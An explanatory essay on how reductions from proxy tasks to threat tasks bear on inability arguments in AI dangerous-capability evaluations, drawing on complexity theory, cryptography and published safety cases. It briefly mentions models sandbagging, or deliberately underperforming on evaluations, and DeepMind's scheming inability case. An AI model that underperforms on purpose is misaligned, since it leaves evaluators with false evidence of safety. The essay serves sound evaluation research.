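# Why algorithmic reductions do not transfer to learned models without capability elicitation

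## Reductions, proxy tasks and inability arguments

AI developers and government institutes test large AI models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding and exploiting security flaws in software. Testing a model on the dangerous task itself (the threat task) is often unsafe or too expensive. In those cases, evaluators give the model a safer or cheaper task (the proxy task) and use the result to argue about whether it can do the threat task. The strength of that argument depends on how the two tasks are connected.

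In theoretical computer science, a reduction is an explicit procedure that turns any solver of one task into a solver of another. Even if an evaluator can write down a procedure that turns any solver of the threat task into a solver of the proxy, a model's failure on the proxy does not by itself show that it cannot do the threat task when its abilities come from training rather than a programmer's instructions. That conclusion also requires capability elicitation, which is the use of prompting, tools, software and training to bring out the best performance a model can give on a task.

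### Tasks, solvers and reductions

The vocabulary comes from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. Goldreich's *P, NP, and NP-Completeness* (2008) distinguishes decision problems from search problems. A decision problem has a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a number is prime. In a search problem, the task is to find a solution, and an instance may have many solutions or none. S(x) denotes the set of valid solutions to an instance x. A function f solves the search problem if f(x) is in S(x) whenever S(x) is nonempty, and f(x) is a special "no solution" symbol otherwise.

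A solver in this strict sense is right on every instance. Language models do not meet that standard on nontrivial tasks, so for them we use "solver" more loosely to mean anything that performs a task at a stated success rate, whether a program, a person, or a model with its prompts and tools. Under this definition, the same model with different tools counts as a different solver.

A reduction solves one task by calling a solver for another. For example, multiplication reduces to squaring. Someone who can only add, subtract, halve and square numbers can still multiply by using ab = ((a + b)² − a² − b²)/2. For 7 and 5, this gives (144 − 49 − 25)/2 = 35. The procedure calls the squaring solver three times and does the remaining arithmetic itself.

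In general, a reduction from one task to a second translates an instance of the first into an instance of the second, calls a solver for the second task, and translates the answer back. It does not specify how the solver works. Goldreich's formal definition requires the reduction to succeed with every function that solves the second task, and counts each call as a single step. A reduction that works with any solver in this way is called a black-box reduction.

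Reductions differ in how many calls to the solver they allow. A Karp reduction, which applies to yes-or-no tasks, makes one call and returns the solver's answer unchanged. *The Karp Dataset* (DiCicco, Olsen and colleagues, 2025) collects 90 proofs built on reductions for training and testing language models. One of its test problems shows how simple a Karp reduction can be. An independent set in a network is a set of points with no links between them, and a vertex cover is a set of points that touches every link. In a network of n points, the points outside an independent set always form a vertex cover, and vice versa. So the question "is there an independent set of k points?" has the same answer as "is there a vertex cover of n − k points?", and the reduction consists of one subtraction and one call.

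A Turing reduction may call the solver many times and may use earlier answers to choose later calls. Multiplication by squaring is one example. Goldreich calls the efficient version a Cook reduction. The number of calls affects only the running time if the solver is perfect, but it also affects the result if the solver makes mistakes. For example, if each call independently succeeds 90 per cent of the time, three calls all succeed only about 73 per cent of the time.

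The procedure must also be easy compared with the task it solves. DiCicco and colleagues point out that a reduction with unlimited time would be vacuous, since it could find the answer by brute force without using the solver. Similarly, if the procedure in an evaluation does the hard part of the proxy task itself, success at the proxy is no evidence of what the solver inside it can do.

### The same form in cryptography

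Cryptographers use reductions to justify trust in new encryption schemes. They cannot test a scheme against every future attack, but they can tie its security to a problem that many people have tried and failed to solve, such as inverting the RSA function, on which a widely used form of encryption rests. Bellare (1999), in *Practice-Oriented Provable-Security*, describes the reduction as a wrapper of simple code around a program that breaks the scheme. The combination breaks RSA, so as long as nobody can break RSA, no program that breaks the scheme exists.

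Bellare finds the usual name for this method, "provable security", somewhat misleading, because the proof only relates the scheme's security to that of something underneath it. He also wants this relation to be quantitative. One of his theorems concerns a method of tagging messages so that the recipient can detect forgeries. An attacker who has seen q correctly tagged messages can forge the tag of a new one with probability at most ε + (3q²n² + 1)/2^l. Here n is the number of blocks in a message, l is the block length of the underlying cipher, and ε is the chance of telling that cipher apart from a random function. Evaluators of AI models also need statements of this type, in which a given success rate at the threat task guarantees a given success rate at the proxy.

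An evaluator relies on one model's result on one test, where a cryptographer relies on the belief that RSA is hard for every program that anyone might write.

### Inability arguments

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The nuclear, aviation and rail industries have long written them. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments that an AI developer could make into four groups: inability, control, trustworthiness and deference. By analogy, someone could argue that a diamond is safe because the potential robber is an infant (inability), is in jail (control) or is a person who does not steal (trustworthiness), or because the head of the security service vouches that the diamond is secure (deference).

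An inability argument claims that a system could not cause the unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) adds that the system would fail even if it attempted to cause serious harm. The argument therefore needs no view about what the model is inclined to do, which is a large part of its appeal. Clymer and colleagues give it a standard structure of six claims:

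1. A red team, meaning people who play the part of the attacker, has identified the strategies by which users or the AI system could cause the harm.
2. The red team has designed proxy tasks such that a system which cannot do them cannot carry out those strategies.
3. The system fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, that is, further training on those tasks.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the system has at the proxy tasks.
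5. The system will remain unable to do them for as long as it is in use.
6. The red team is good enough at finding strategies, compared with real users and with the system itself.

Evaluators use proxy tasks because the real tasks would be dangerous to run. Nobody should test whether a model can develop a biological weapon by letting it try. One example from Clymer and colleagues is closer to ordinary software work. For a model that might break into a laboratory's servers, the proxy task is to identify weaknesses in a login system from a list of relevant information.

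Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) worked out the scheme for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They start from a risk model, for example a technical non-expert who uses the AI system to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. From this they derive proxy tasks, mostly capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player must break into a purpose-built system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. They then replace the claim that the system is poor at discovering vulnerabilities with the claim that it fails a suite of vulnerability-discovery tasks, a step they call substitution. This is valid only if the tasks and the test conditions represent the real world, an assumption they support with expert opinion or baseline experiments. A reduction is attractive here because it would replace that judgement with a proof.

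The UK AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* describes the inability argument as implicit whenever people use capability evaluations to show that a system is safe. The institute thinks the argument is good for systems of low capability, but expects confidence in it to fall as test results approach the thresholds for danger. Clymer and colleagues similarly rate capability evaluations as potentially strong evidence that scales badly, since a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities.

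Google DeepMind has published an inability argument for a real model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It claims that a misaligned model needs two abilities to cause severe harm: stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, and situational awareness, which is knowledge of its own circumstances. DeepMind then uses results on proxy tasks to argue that the model lacks at least one of them. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) disputes that severe harm requires stealth. In July 2024, for example, a single faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems without any concealment. The reviewers also could not establish whether "AI model" in the argument meant the language model alone or the model with its memory, tools and surrounding software. These are different solvers, so a failure by the language model alone is weak evidence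 about what the full system can do.

A later safety case uses DeepMind's argument as one of its branches. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists objections to that branch, including that two of its claims rest on the same proxy-evaluation method and that no independent evaluations support them. The paper finds a strong case for removing the branch and relying on control measures.

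### Elicitation

An evaluator can show that a model has an ability with one convincing demonstration, but showing that it lacks the ability requires ruling out other reasons for a poor score. Clymer and colleagues mention that careful prompting can sometimes greatly improve a language model's performance, so a low score may reflect a bad prompt. They also expect that more advanced systems might sandbag, or deliberately underperform on an evaluation.

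Elicitation is the attempt to rule out such reasons by getting the best performance out of the model before drawing any conclusion. It can be as simple as a better prompt, or it can involve a scaffold, which is ordinary code around the model that prepares its inputs, calls it, checks its outputs and combines them. Another method is fine-tuning on human demonstrations, in which red-teamers carry out the proxy task themselves and developers train the model on the record of what they did. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues called this the gold standard for inability arguments, but conceded in the same report that its assumptions were not well understood.

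### An example: two versions of a program

An example from software security combines these elements. The threat task, T, is to produce an input that triggers a flaw in a given program. The proxy task, P, is to identify which of two versions of a program, one of them patched, has the flaw. T is a search problem that usually has many valid answers, whereas P is a choice between two, so guessing scores 50 per cent. P is also easy to mark, and the evaluator doesn't end up with a collection of working attack inputs to guard.

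The reduction, R, solves P by calling a solver for T:

1. Take the two versions, A and B, in random order.
2. Call the threat solver on A and then on B, and keep the input that it returns for each.
3. In a sandbox, an isolated environment where a crash does no damage, run each version on its own input and record whether the flaw appears.
4. If the flaw appears in one version, answer with that version.
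5. If it appears in neither, choose between A and B by tossing a coin.

If the sandbox detects this particular flaw and ignores unrelated crashes, step 4 never gives a wrong answer, because the patched version cannot show the flaw. The solver's output for the patched version does not matter. Goldreich's ideal solver would report that no solution exists. A model may well return nonsense or falsely report success, but the sandbox run filters this out.

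If the threat solver triggers the flaw in a share s of flawed programs, the procedure is right in all of those cases and in half of the others, so its success rate is s + (1 − s)/2, or (1 + s)/2. A solver that succeeds 60 per cent of the time yields 80 per cent on the proxy, and one that never succeeds yields 50 per cent, the same as flipping a coin.

R calls the solver twice, so it is a Turing reduction, and it works with any solver. R does not analyse any code itself. In complexity theory terms, the proxy reduces to the threat task, and the direction of the reduction will matter.

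When the solver is a model M, the procedure and the model together form a composite system, R[M]. Running R[M] would mean running the threat task twice for every question, and the proxy was meant to avoid that task entirely. The convenient test is therefore a standalone test, in which M receives the two versions and the question but not the procedure.

Suppose M scores 50 per cent on the standalone test and so fails the proxy. Concluding that M cannot do the threat task requires a further premise, even though the reduction turns any solver of the threat task into a solver of the proxy.

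## Which way the reduction must run

A reduction between a proxy task and a threat task can run in either direction, but only one direction supports an inability argument. The reduction must solve the proxy by calling a threat solver. Anyone with a threat solver then also has a proxy solver, so failure on the proxy can be evidence against the threat capability.

If the procedure instead solves the threat task by calling a proxy solver, a pass on the proxy is alarming, because the model can do the threat task with the procedure's help. A model that fails the proxy may still be able to do the threat task some other way, so a fail is uninformative. Course slides from Hobart and William Smith Colleges (2025) give the general rule that if A reduces to B, then B is at least as hard as A, but A could be easier because another algorithm for it may exist.

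| Result | Proxy reduces to threat task (the procedure calls a threat solver) | Threat task reduces to proxy (the procedure calls a proxy solver) |
|---|---|---|
| Model passes the proxy | Shows little: the model may have another way of doing the proxy | Alarming: the model plus the procedure can do the threat task |
| Model fails the proxy | Can count against the threat capability | Shows nothing: the model may have another way of doing the threat task |

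A failure in the first direction can count as evidence but does not always, because a standalone test leaves out the procedure. The two-version test for software flaws runs in this direction. Passing it is weak evidence of danger, because a model might pass just by recognising what a patch looks like.

Some pairs of tasks reduce to each other. Multiplication reduces to squaring, as the previous section showed, and squaring reduces to multiplication because squaring a number means multiplying it by itself. For such pairs, an evaluator can learn something from either result.

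### Breaking RSA and factoring

RSA encryption is a useful case because cryptographers know a general reduction in only one direction. An RSA public key consists of an exponent e and a large number N, the product of two secret primes p and q. To encrypt a message, represented as a number m, the sender raises m to the power e and keeps the remainder on division by N, written m^e mod N. The key's owner has a private exponent d, chosen so that ed leaves a remainder of 1 on division by (p − 1)(q − 1). Raising the encrypted message to the power d mod N recovers m.

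Someone with a factoring solver can decrypt the message without the private key:

1. Call the factoring solver on N to get p and q.
2. Calculate (p − 1)(q − 1) and from it d, which is quick even for very large numbers.
3. Raise the encrypted message to the power d, mod N.

With N = 33 and e = 3, the message 4 encrypts to 4^3 mod 33, which is 31. Factoring 33 gives 3 and 11, so (p − 1)(q − 1) is 20 and d is 7, because 3 × 7 = 21, which is 1 mod 20. Then 31^7 mod 33 is 4, the original message.

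Breaking RSA reduces to factoring, because a system that could factor N would need only a few more lines of arithmetic to break RSA. If factoring is the threat task and breaking RSA is the proxy, failure to break RSA is therefore evidence against factoring ability.

Suppose instead that an evaluator worries about a model reading RSA-encrypted messages and tests it by asking it to factor large numbers. If the model fails, this is not evidence that it cannot break RSA, since there may be a way to decrypt messages without factoring the RSA modulus N. Nobody knows whether there is a general, efficient procedure for factoring N using a solver that decrypts RSA messages.

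A solver that recovers the private exponent d, and not just individual messages, does allow its user to factor N. In the example, ed − 1 = 20, and any number that shares no factor with 33 leaves a remainder of 1 when raised to the power 20. The user repeatedly halves this exponent to look for a square root of 1 modulo 33 other than 1 and −1. For example, 5^5 mod 33 is 23, and 23² = 529, which is one more than 16 × 33. So 23² − 1, which equals 22 × 24, is a multiple of 33, although neither 22 nor 24 is. The greatest common divisor of 22 and 33 is 11, one of the secret primes. Some starting numbers, such as 2, do not work, and the user then tries another. Recovering RSA private keys and factoring therefore reduce to each other, but if a test plan describes the task only as "breaking RSA", it is unclear which inferences are valid.

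Cook's *New RSA number factored* reports that the largest RSA number factored so far is RSA-260, which has 260 digits, or 862 bits. The recommended minimum for keys is 2,048 bits, and Cook estimates that breaking a key of that size would take roughly ten billion times more effort. Scientific American also concludes that the result does not endanger the RSA encryption now in use. Both assessments assume that the attacker factors the key, but confidence in RSA also depends on the absence of a shortcut that avoids factoring.

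Even when the reduction runs in the useful direction, failure on the proxy is not evidence about easier instances of the threat task. The procedure passes the factoring solver the same N that appears in the key, so failure to decrypt messages under a 2,048-bit key is evidence about factoring 2,048-bit numbers. A model that fails might still be able to factor an 862-bit number such as RSA-260. An evaluator therefore has to check which instances the procedure generates.

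### Why people reverse the direction

The word "reduce" is part of the problem. In ordinary English it means to make something smaller or simpler, so "a cyberattack reduces to finding a flaw and exploiting it" sounds like a reason to test those two skills. In the technical sense, the sentence describes a procedure that carries out the attack by calling a flaw-finder and an exploit-writer. This reduction runs in the wrong direction for an inability argument, because it shows that the two proxy skills are sufficient for the attack, not that they are necessary.

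The useful direction also runs against how people usually solve problems. They start with the task they care about and look for something that would help them do it, so someone worried about cyberattacks will naturally start with the attack. The reduction in an inability argument starts with the proxy and treats the ability to attack as already available. *Iteratively Intervening with the "Most Difficult" Topics of an Algorithms and Complexity Course* (Enström and Kann, 2014) makes the same observation about proofs that a problem is hard, which reduce a known hard problem to the new one.

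Translating a new problem into one already known to be difficult does not show that the new problem is difficult, because easy problems often translate into difficult ones. *What's the most painless way to implement a large search on a computer?*, a project write-up on the website of the Australian Mathematical Sciences Institute (AMSI), wrongly says that the new problem must be similarly difficult. An exercise about driving to Seattle, in slides from a later run of the course at Hobart and William Smith Colleges (2026), is a counterexample. It reduces to finding a shortest path in a network, which takes time proportional to n², but a simple method solves it in time proportional to n once the input is in order.

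*Identification and addressing reduction-related misconceptions* (Gal-Ezer and Trakhtenbrot, 2016) traces students' misconceptions mainly to a false rule that bigger sets or problems are harder. The set of all possible strings of text is a counterexample. It contains every other set of strings, including some that no program can recognise, yet recognising it is trivial because the answer is always yes. A similar intuition can mislead evaluators into assuming that anyone who fails a short exercise must also fail at a real attack, because the attack is a bigger undertaking.

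Another habit is to choose an impressive task as the test. The machine-learning researcher David Duvenaud discussed this in *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds* (2024), a talk about evaluations he had worked on with a team at Anthropic. He points out that it is easy to design a task that would be frightening if a model could do it, such as guessing someone's password from looking at them. But a person who cannot do this may still be dangerous.

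Such tasks are useful for detecting danger, but problems arise when an evaluator also uses them to conclude that a model is safe. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes developers who plan to act, for example by withholding a model from release, if it can do the proxy tasks, and who implicitly assume that a model that performs poorly on them is unlikely to be dangerous. For success on a proxy to indicate danger, being able to do the proxy must be enough to do the threat task, perhaps with some help from ordinary code. For failure to indicate safety, any model that can do the threat task must be one that could be made to do the proxy. A single task may meet both conditions, but each condition needs its own argument.

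### Evidence from teaching

Teachers of theoretical computer science regularly see students reduce in the wrong direction. On an Ohio Wesleyan University teaching blog, an instructor calls this "probably the #1 most common issue" students have with reductions. In *From Theory to Practice*, Crescenzi, Enström and Kann (2013) also describe getting the direction right as hard for students, based on their experience at universities in Florence and Stockholm.

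Enström and Kann give the most detail. About 150 students a year take their third-year algorithms course at KTH in Stockholm. When asked to prove that a new problem is hard, some of them reduce the new problem to a known hard one. This shows only that a solver for the hard problem would also solve the new one. To let students make the mistake before it affected their grades, the teachers added a programming exercise. Students choose one of two known hard problems and write code that turns its instances into instances of a new problem. An automatic system runs the code on secret test cases and reports, for example, whether a "yes" instance has become a "no" instance.

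In 2012, the teaching assistants who marked the work reported no reductions in the wrong direction, unlike in all previous years. But when students rated their confidence in eight skills from 0 to 100, before and after the complexity part of the course, deciding which direction a reduction should go showed the smallest average gain in both years. The gain was 22 points among 35 students in 2012, compared with 39 to 55 points for the other seven skills, and 47 points among 72 students in 2013, compared with 56 to 66 points for the others.

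These results are only suggestive, because the course had no control group and several other teaching changes happened at the same time. The first-attempt pass rate on the complexity homework was 73 per cent in the year before the project, 87 per cent in 2012 and 69 per cent in 2013. Enström and Kann also found very little correlation between confidence and performance, so the ratings may not measure how often students get the direction wrong. Every year some students still complain that they lost time in the programming exercise by reducing the wrong way, though the teachers regard this mistake as a valuable experience.

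Crescenzi and colleagues also tried a written exercise that tests only the direction of reductions. Students see letters joined by arrows, where an arrow from A to B means that A reduces to B, and are told that B is NP-complete, which means it belongs to a class of hard problems. They must mark what they know for certain about the other problems. An arrow from B to C shows that C is at least as hard as B, but an arrow from A to B shows only that A is no harder than B. The exercise hides what the problems are about, so students cannot rely on which one looks difficult. Enström and Kann report that students did not find it especially difficult in the exam, which suggests that people can learn the rule fairly easily when nothing else distracts them.

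Armoni, Gal-Ezer and Hazzan had earlier studied whether students use reductions at all, but did not measure reversals. *Reductive thinking in undergraduate CS courses* describes interviews with students at two stages of their degree and a questionnaire for nine prospective computer science teachers. All of them received the same four introductory problems, and students about to finish courses on algorithms and computational models also received five problems on algorithms and three on computational models. First-year students hardly ever used a reduction, while more advanced students were more aware of the technique. Enström and Kann cite Armoni's related finding that students tend to "open up the black box" and solve the original problem directly. An evaluator who starts thinking about how the threat solver works can lose track of the reduction's direction in the same way.

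### Checking the direction with code

Writing the procedure as code settles the matter. If X reduces to Y, then X is the name of the function and Y is the function that it calls. The RSA procedure looks like this in Python:

```python
def break_rsa(N, e, message):
    p, q = factor(N)
    d = pow(e, -1, (p - 1) * (q - 1))
    return pow(message, d, N)
```

For an inability argument, the function for the proxy task must call the solver for the threat task. Here, `break_rsa` calls `factor`, so the code supports inferring an inability to factor from a failure to break RSA, but not the reverse.

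The evaluator can then run the code. *Karp* (Zhang, Hartline and Dimoulas, 2022) presents a programming language for writing and testing reductions. It describes reductions as programs that mostly go unimplemented, and notes that the ones students write by hand often work in many cases but not all. An evaluator can similarly test the function with a stand-in for the threat solver, such as a table of small numbers with their known factors, and check that the function returns the right answers. It is also worth replacing the stand-in with one that returns nonsense. If the function still succeeds more often than guessing would, the procedure is doing the proxy task without the threat solver.

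Sometimes nobody can write the function. One standard test Duvenaud mentions is to convince a person to give $20 to charity. If the threat task is to persuade any stranger to do anything, the function is one line that calls the persuader with this request. But if the threat task is to run an investment fraud over several months, a solver for it may be useless for raising donations in a short conversation. The evaluator can still argue that the two skills tend to go together, but this is a judgement about people and models and no longer a reduction.

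### What safety documents ask of a proxy

In their cyberattack template, Goemans and colleagues define proxy tasks as concrete, testable tasks on which performance correlates with the high-level capability of concern. But correlation has no direction, so an evaluator cannot use it to determine whether a pass or a fail is the informative result.

Suppose out of 100 models, 50 can do both the proxy and the threat task, 40 can do neither, and 10 can do only the threat task. The correlation between the two abilities is about 0.82, yet 10 of the 50 models that fail the proxy are dangerous. Now suppose the last 10 models can do only the proxy instead. The correlation is the same, but none of the models that fail the proxy can do the threat task.

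Elsewhere in the template, Goemans and colleagues ask for more than correlation. They consider the proxy tasks and thresholds adequate if failure on either of two test suites, one for discovering vulnerabilities and one for exploiting them, implies that the risk is of no concern. They accept two kinds of support for the tasks. The tasks can resemble necessary steps of the attack, or performance on them can strongly predict success at tasks essential to it. The first kind is closer to what a reduction provides, while the second still depends on a statistical pattern that may not hold for a new model. They also warn that evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks that the system happens to do badly on.

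Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, state the requirement more strictly. A proxy is valid only if a system that fails it cannot do the dangerous task, so success at the proxy must be a necessary condition for doing the task. The argument fails if there is another way to do the task that nobody anticipated. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators might be able to rule this out for human misuse if the evaluators understand the threats as well as the attackers do. They do not see how to justify ruling it out for AI systems acting on their own, because such systems might cause harm in inhuman ways that do not require the proxy skills.

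Their objection applies to many plausible proxies. Suppose the threat task is to take control of a power station's computers and the proxy is to discover a vulnerability in their software. An attacker with a stolen password can take control without discovering any vulnerability. A function that tried to solve the proxy by calling the threat solver might therefore get back a break-in that used no vulnerability, and it would have nothing to report. Defining the threat task as finding and exploiting a software vulnerability would repair the reduction, but the argument would no longer cover attacks that use stolen passwords.

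Where a black-box reduction exists, it addresses the worry about inhuman methods better than expert judgement can, because the procedure works with any threat solver, whether or not a human would recognise the solver's methods. It can also help evaluators set thresholds. Duvenaud says his team found it very hard to defend claims about what levels of hacking, planning and social engineering would be dangerous in combination. A reduction fixes the proxy score that a threat solver of a given strength would reach with the procedure, which gives the evaluator a starting threshold.

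A reduction cannot show that the evaluator has thought of every threat, which Barnett and Thiergart list as a separate assumption. It also cannot justify the password-guessing test, because a capable attacker would not necessarily be able to read passwords from people's faces. Finally, Barnett and Thiergart's condition applies to the AI system that the evaluator actually tests, but a reduction meets it only for the composite R[M].

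## Why a model that can do the threat task may fail the proxy

To draw a conclusion about M from a standalone test, an evaluator needs a premise about elicitation as well as a reduction.

### The argument step by step

A valid reduction guarantees that, for every solver S, if S can do T, then R[S] can do P. In the two-version example, 60 per cent success at T guarantees 80 per cent at P.

The guarantee is that if a model M can do T, then R[M] can do P. This is equivalent to its contrapositive, that if R[M] cannot do P, then M cannot do T. So if an evaluator runs the composite and it scores well below 80 per cent, they can conclude, apart from statistical error, that M does not reach 60 per cent on the threat task.

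In a standalone test, the evaluator observes only that M fails P, and the contrapositive does not apply to that observation. Suppose that, when asked, M finds a triggering input for 60 per cent of flawed programs, but always answers "A" when asked to compare two versions. Because the versions come in random order, M scores 50 per cent. The reduction is valid and the test result is accurate, yet M can do the threat task. Real models may not behave like this, but one consistent counterexample is enough to invalidate the inference.

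The missing step is the elicitation premise: if R[M] can do P, then at least one of the elicitation procedures tried would have shown it. With this premise the argument is valid:

1. If M can do T, then R[M] can do P (the reduction).
2. If R[M] can do P, then at least one of the elicitation procedures tried would have produced a pass (the elicitation premise).
3. None of them produced a pass (the test results).
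4. Therefore M cannot do T.

The model in the counterexample makes line 2 false. If the evaluator's only procedure was to ask the question plainly, line 2 means that M would pass without R whenever it would pass with R. If one of the procedures was to run R[M], line 2 is automatically true, but the evaluator then has to run the threat task.

Safety frameworks already contain versions of this premise. Barnett and Thiergart list adequate elicitation as an assumption separate from the proxy's validity, and the standard structure from Clymer and colleagues includes it as the claim about fine-tuning. Goemans and colleagues require a safety case to explain why the evaluation is sufficient evidence that the model cannot do the proxy task. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025), a framework for models that might manipulate people, notes that dangerous capability evaluations assume the model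 is performing as well as it can.

A reduction makes the elicitation requirement easier to meet. The evaluator only has to argue that the tests got M to perform as well on the proxy as a single known procedure would, rather than that they brought out the best performance M could give by any route.

### Why complexity theory and cryptography do not need the premise

Complexity theorists use reductions to argue about all efficient algorithms at once. They call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the input, such as n² or n³. Suppose S solves T in at most n³ steps, and R does n² steps of its own work and calls S twice on inputs of size up to 2n. Then R[S] takes at most n² + 2(2n)³ = n² + 16n³ steps, which is still a polynomial. Combining an efficient algorithm with R therefore produces another efficient algorithm, a property mathematicians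 call closure under composition.

An algorithmic reduction relies on closure where an argument about a model needs an elicitation premise. If an efficient algorithm S solved T, then R[S] would be an efficient algorithm that solves P, contradicting the claim that no efficient algorithm solves P. This holds whether or not S would have solved P by itself.

Cryptographers usually work with a fixed limit on an attacker's resources rather than a polynomial one. In the standard pattern, which Bernstein and Lange (2013) describe in *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete*, the "insecurity" of a cipher is the highest success probability of any attack within the limit, so it already covers attacks that contain other attacks. The theorem about message tags mentioned earlier turns an attack on the tags into an attack on the cipher. In the version they quote, an attack that takes time t and sees q messages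 of n blocks each becomes one that sees nq examples and takes time t plus an amount roughly proportional to nql, where l is the block length. The cipher has to withstand attackers with these slightly larger resources.

The cipher's hardness is still a conjecture. Bernstein and Lange explain that the reduction lets specialists study one cipher intensively instead of hundreds of protocols built on it. Evaluators would similarly like to use one well-studied proxy for many threats.

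But a claim about one trained model M does not automatically apply to R[M], because running M inside the reduction R makes a different system. The table compares four claims.

| Claim | Does it cover the composite? |
|---|---|
| No efficient algorithm solves P | Yes, because R combined with an efficient algorithm is efficient |
| No attack within a given cost limit breaks the cipher | Yes, if the limit leaves room for the cost of R |
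| M fails P when it receives only the question | No |
| Nobody can build a system around M that does P | Yes, but a standalone test does not establish it |

A safety case needs something like the last claim, because an inability argument has to hold in every realistic setting, including one where someone wraps M in a few lines of code.

### What the model has to do without the procedure

In the two-version example, R contains decisions that its author made in advance. In a standalone test, a model that is to benefit from its threat skill has to make these decisions itself:

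1. It has to notice that the skill is relevant. The question asks for a comparison, so M may treat it as an exercise in reading code and choose the version that looks less careful.
2. It has to find the translation. M might think of running the programs but look for any input on which they behave differently, and such a difference may have nothing to do with the flaw.
3. It has to carry out the translation. R gives the solver one complete program at a time. M has both versions in front of it, perhaps differing by a single character, and can confuse them.
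4. It has to call on its own skill. R does this twice, each time with a fresh context, so that nothing from one attempt affects the other, and with the prompt and tools that M needs for the threat task. Without R, M may try only once, run out of space for its reasoning, or carry a mistaken idea over from one version to the other. It may also decline to write an attack that it would write under a different prompt.
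5. It has to check the results. Without R's sandbox, M has to predict what the program will do and may wrongly believe that its input works on the patched version.
6. It has to translate back. If neither input triggers the flaw, M may answer that both versions are safe, whereas R would toss a coin.

M can fail at any of these steps and still be able to do the threat task. Someone who wants an attack input would ask for one directly, which avoids most of the steps.

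Failure at an early step can hide almost all of the skill. Suppose that M attempts the procedure on only one question in ten, carries it out perfectly on those questions, and guesses on the rest. If its success rate at the threat task is 60 per cent, it scores 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 50 = 53 per cent on the proxy. An evaluator would need a long test to distinguish this score from guessing.

The same gap between a skill and its uses is easier to see in ordinary software. In *Problem Reductions at Scale*, Pan, An and Liu (2026) used AI coding agents to build a library of 265 reductions among 190 types of problem. A solver added for one type immediately becomes available for every type that a chain of reductions connects to that type.

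The solver becomes more useful because the library contains the translation code. On its own, a linear constraint solver cannot schedule an airline's crews until someone writes the scheduling problem as constraints. A trained model may have such translations between some of its skills but not others, and the existence of the reduction R on paper is no evidence either way.

### Solvers that exist and solvers that someone has

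The statement "M can do T" is ambiguous because M may succeed with one prompt and fail with another. It could mean that a successful prompt exists, or that someone could find one. Cryptographers have faced a similar ambiguity.

A hash function turns a text of any length into a string of fixed length. A collision is a pair of different texts that produce the same string. There are more texts than strings, so collisions must exist, and so must a short program that prints one. People who call a hash function secure mean that nobody knows an efficient algorithm that outputs a collision. They can't mean that no such algorithm exists, as Rogaway (2007) points out in *Formalizing Human Ignorance*.

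This makes the usual kind of security theorem empty. It would state that if an effective attack on some protocol exists, then an effective way to find collisions exists, but the way to find collisions exists whether or not the attack does. Rogaway instead proposes theorems about what people know or possess. In one version, anyone who knows the code of an attack on the protocol also knows the code of a collision-finder. In a stronger, black-box version, anyone who possesses effective means of attacking the protocol also possesses effective means of finding collisions. The means could be a sealed device, a large program or a brain, and the owner does not need to understand how it works.

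A trained model fits this description well. But the person in Rogaway's theorem has both the means of attack and a written procedure for using them, whereas a standalone test leaves out the procedure.

Prompts raise a version of the collision problem. For any program with a flaw, there is a prompt that contains an input that triggers the flaw and asks the model to repeat it. If a successful prompt only had to exist, any model that can copy text would count as able to do the threat task. It is more useful to ask whether someone who does not already have the answer could find a prompt that works.

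Bernstein and Lange found that the standard definitions of security for ciphers fail in a similar way. One of their attacks is meant to distinguish the output of AES, a widely used cipher, from random data. It takes two blocks of output, adds a short string, hashes the result and reports the first bit. For each string, this bit is slightly biased on AES output, purely by chance, and some strings give a larger bias than others. An attacker who had a very good string could use it quickly, but finding one would take far more computation than a conventional attack. Bernstein and Lange stress that users of AES have nothing to worry about. The standard definitions count only the computation needed to run an attack, not the computation needed to find it, so they underestimate how much such attacks require.

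They recommend changing the definitions, partly to require that someone can actually construct the attack. Evaluators need a comparable limit on the elicitation premise. The premise should cover only the prompts, scaffolds and training that a realistic user could find, plus those the model could devise for itself if the worry is a model acting alone. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators may be able to justify claims of adequate elicitation and proxy validity for misuse, but that it is unclear how they could do so for autonomous capabilities. They add that the misuse case may require evaluators and attackers to have unequal tools and access.

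The same limit applies inside the composite R[M]. If the evaluator gives M a poor prompt for the threat task, a failure on the proxy rules out success at the threat task only for M with that prompt.

Rogaway's work also gives evaluators a reason to insist on a written procedure. Bernstein and Lange describe a dispute over Bellare's proof about a message-authentication method called NMAC. The proof showed that if a fast attack on NMAC exists, then so does a fast attack on a simpler function inside it. The cryptographers Koblitz and Menezes objected that the proof gave no fast way to construct the second attack from the first. An evaluator with only such an existence proof would have no R to run.

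### Procedures that assume one way of doing the threat task

A procedure can be explicit and still fall short of a reduction, because it works only with solvers of a certain type. In 2004, Reingold, Trevisan and Vadhan, in *Notions of Reducibility between Cryptographic Primitives*, classified reductions partly by how much they depend on the solver's inner workings. They studied proofs that turn any attacker who breaks a cryptographic scheme into an attacker who breaks a simpler component of the scheme. They distinguished three black-box types:

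- In a fully black-box reduction, a single procedure works with every attacker and only calls it, without using its code.
- In a semi-black-box reduction, each efficient attacker may need its own procedure, and the attacker may call the component while it runs.
- In a weakly black-box reduction, each efficient attacker may again need its own procedure, but the proof does not have to cover attackers that call the component.

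The threat solver corresponds to the attacker here. Evaluators need a fully black-box reduction, in which one procedure works with every threat solver, because they can write that procedure before seeing the model. If each threat solver only has some procedure that works with it, the evaluator has to find one that works with M, and that procedure may depend on details of M that nobody understands.

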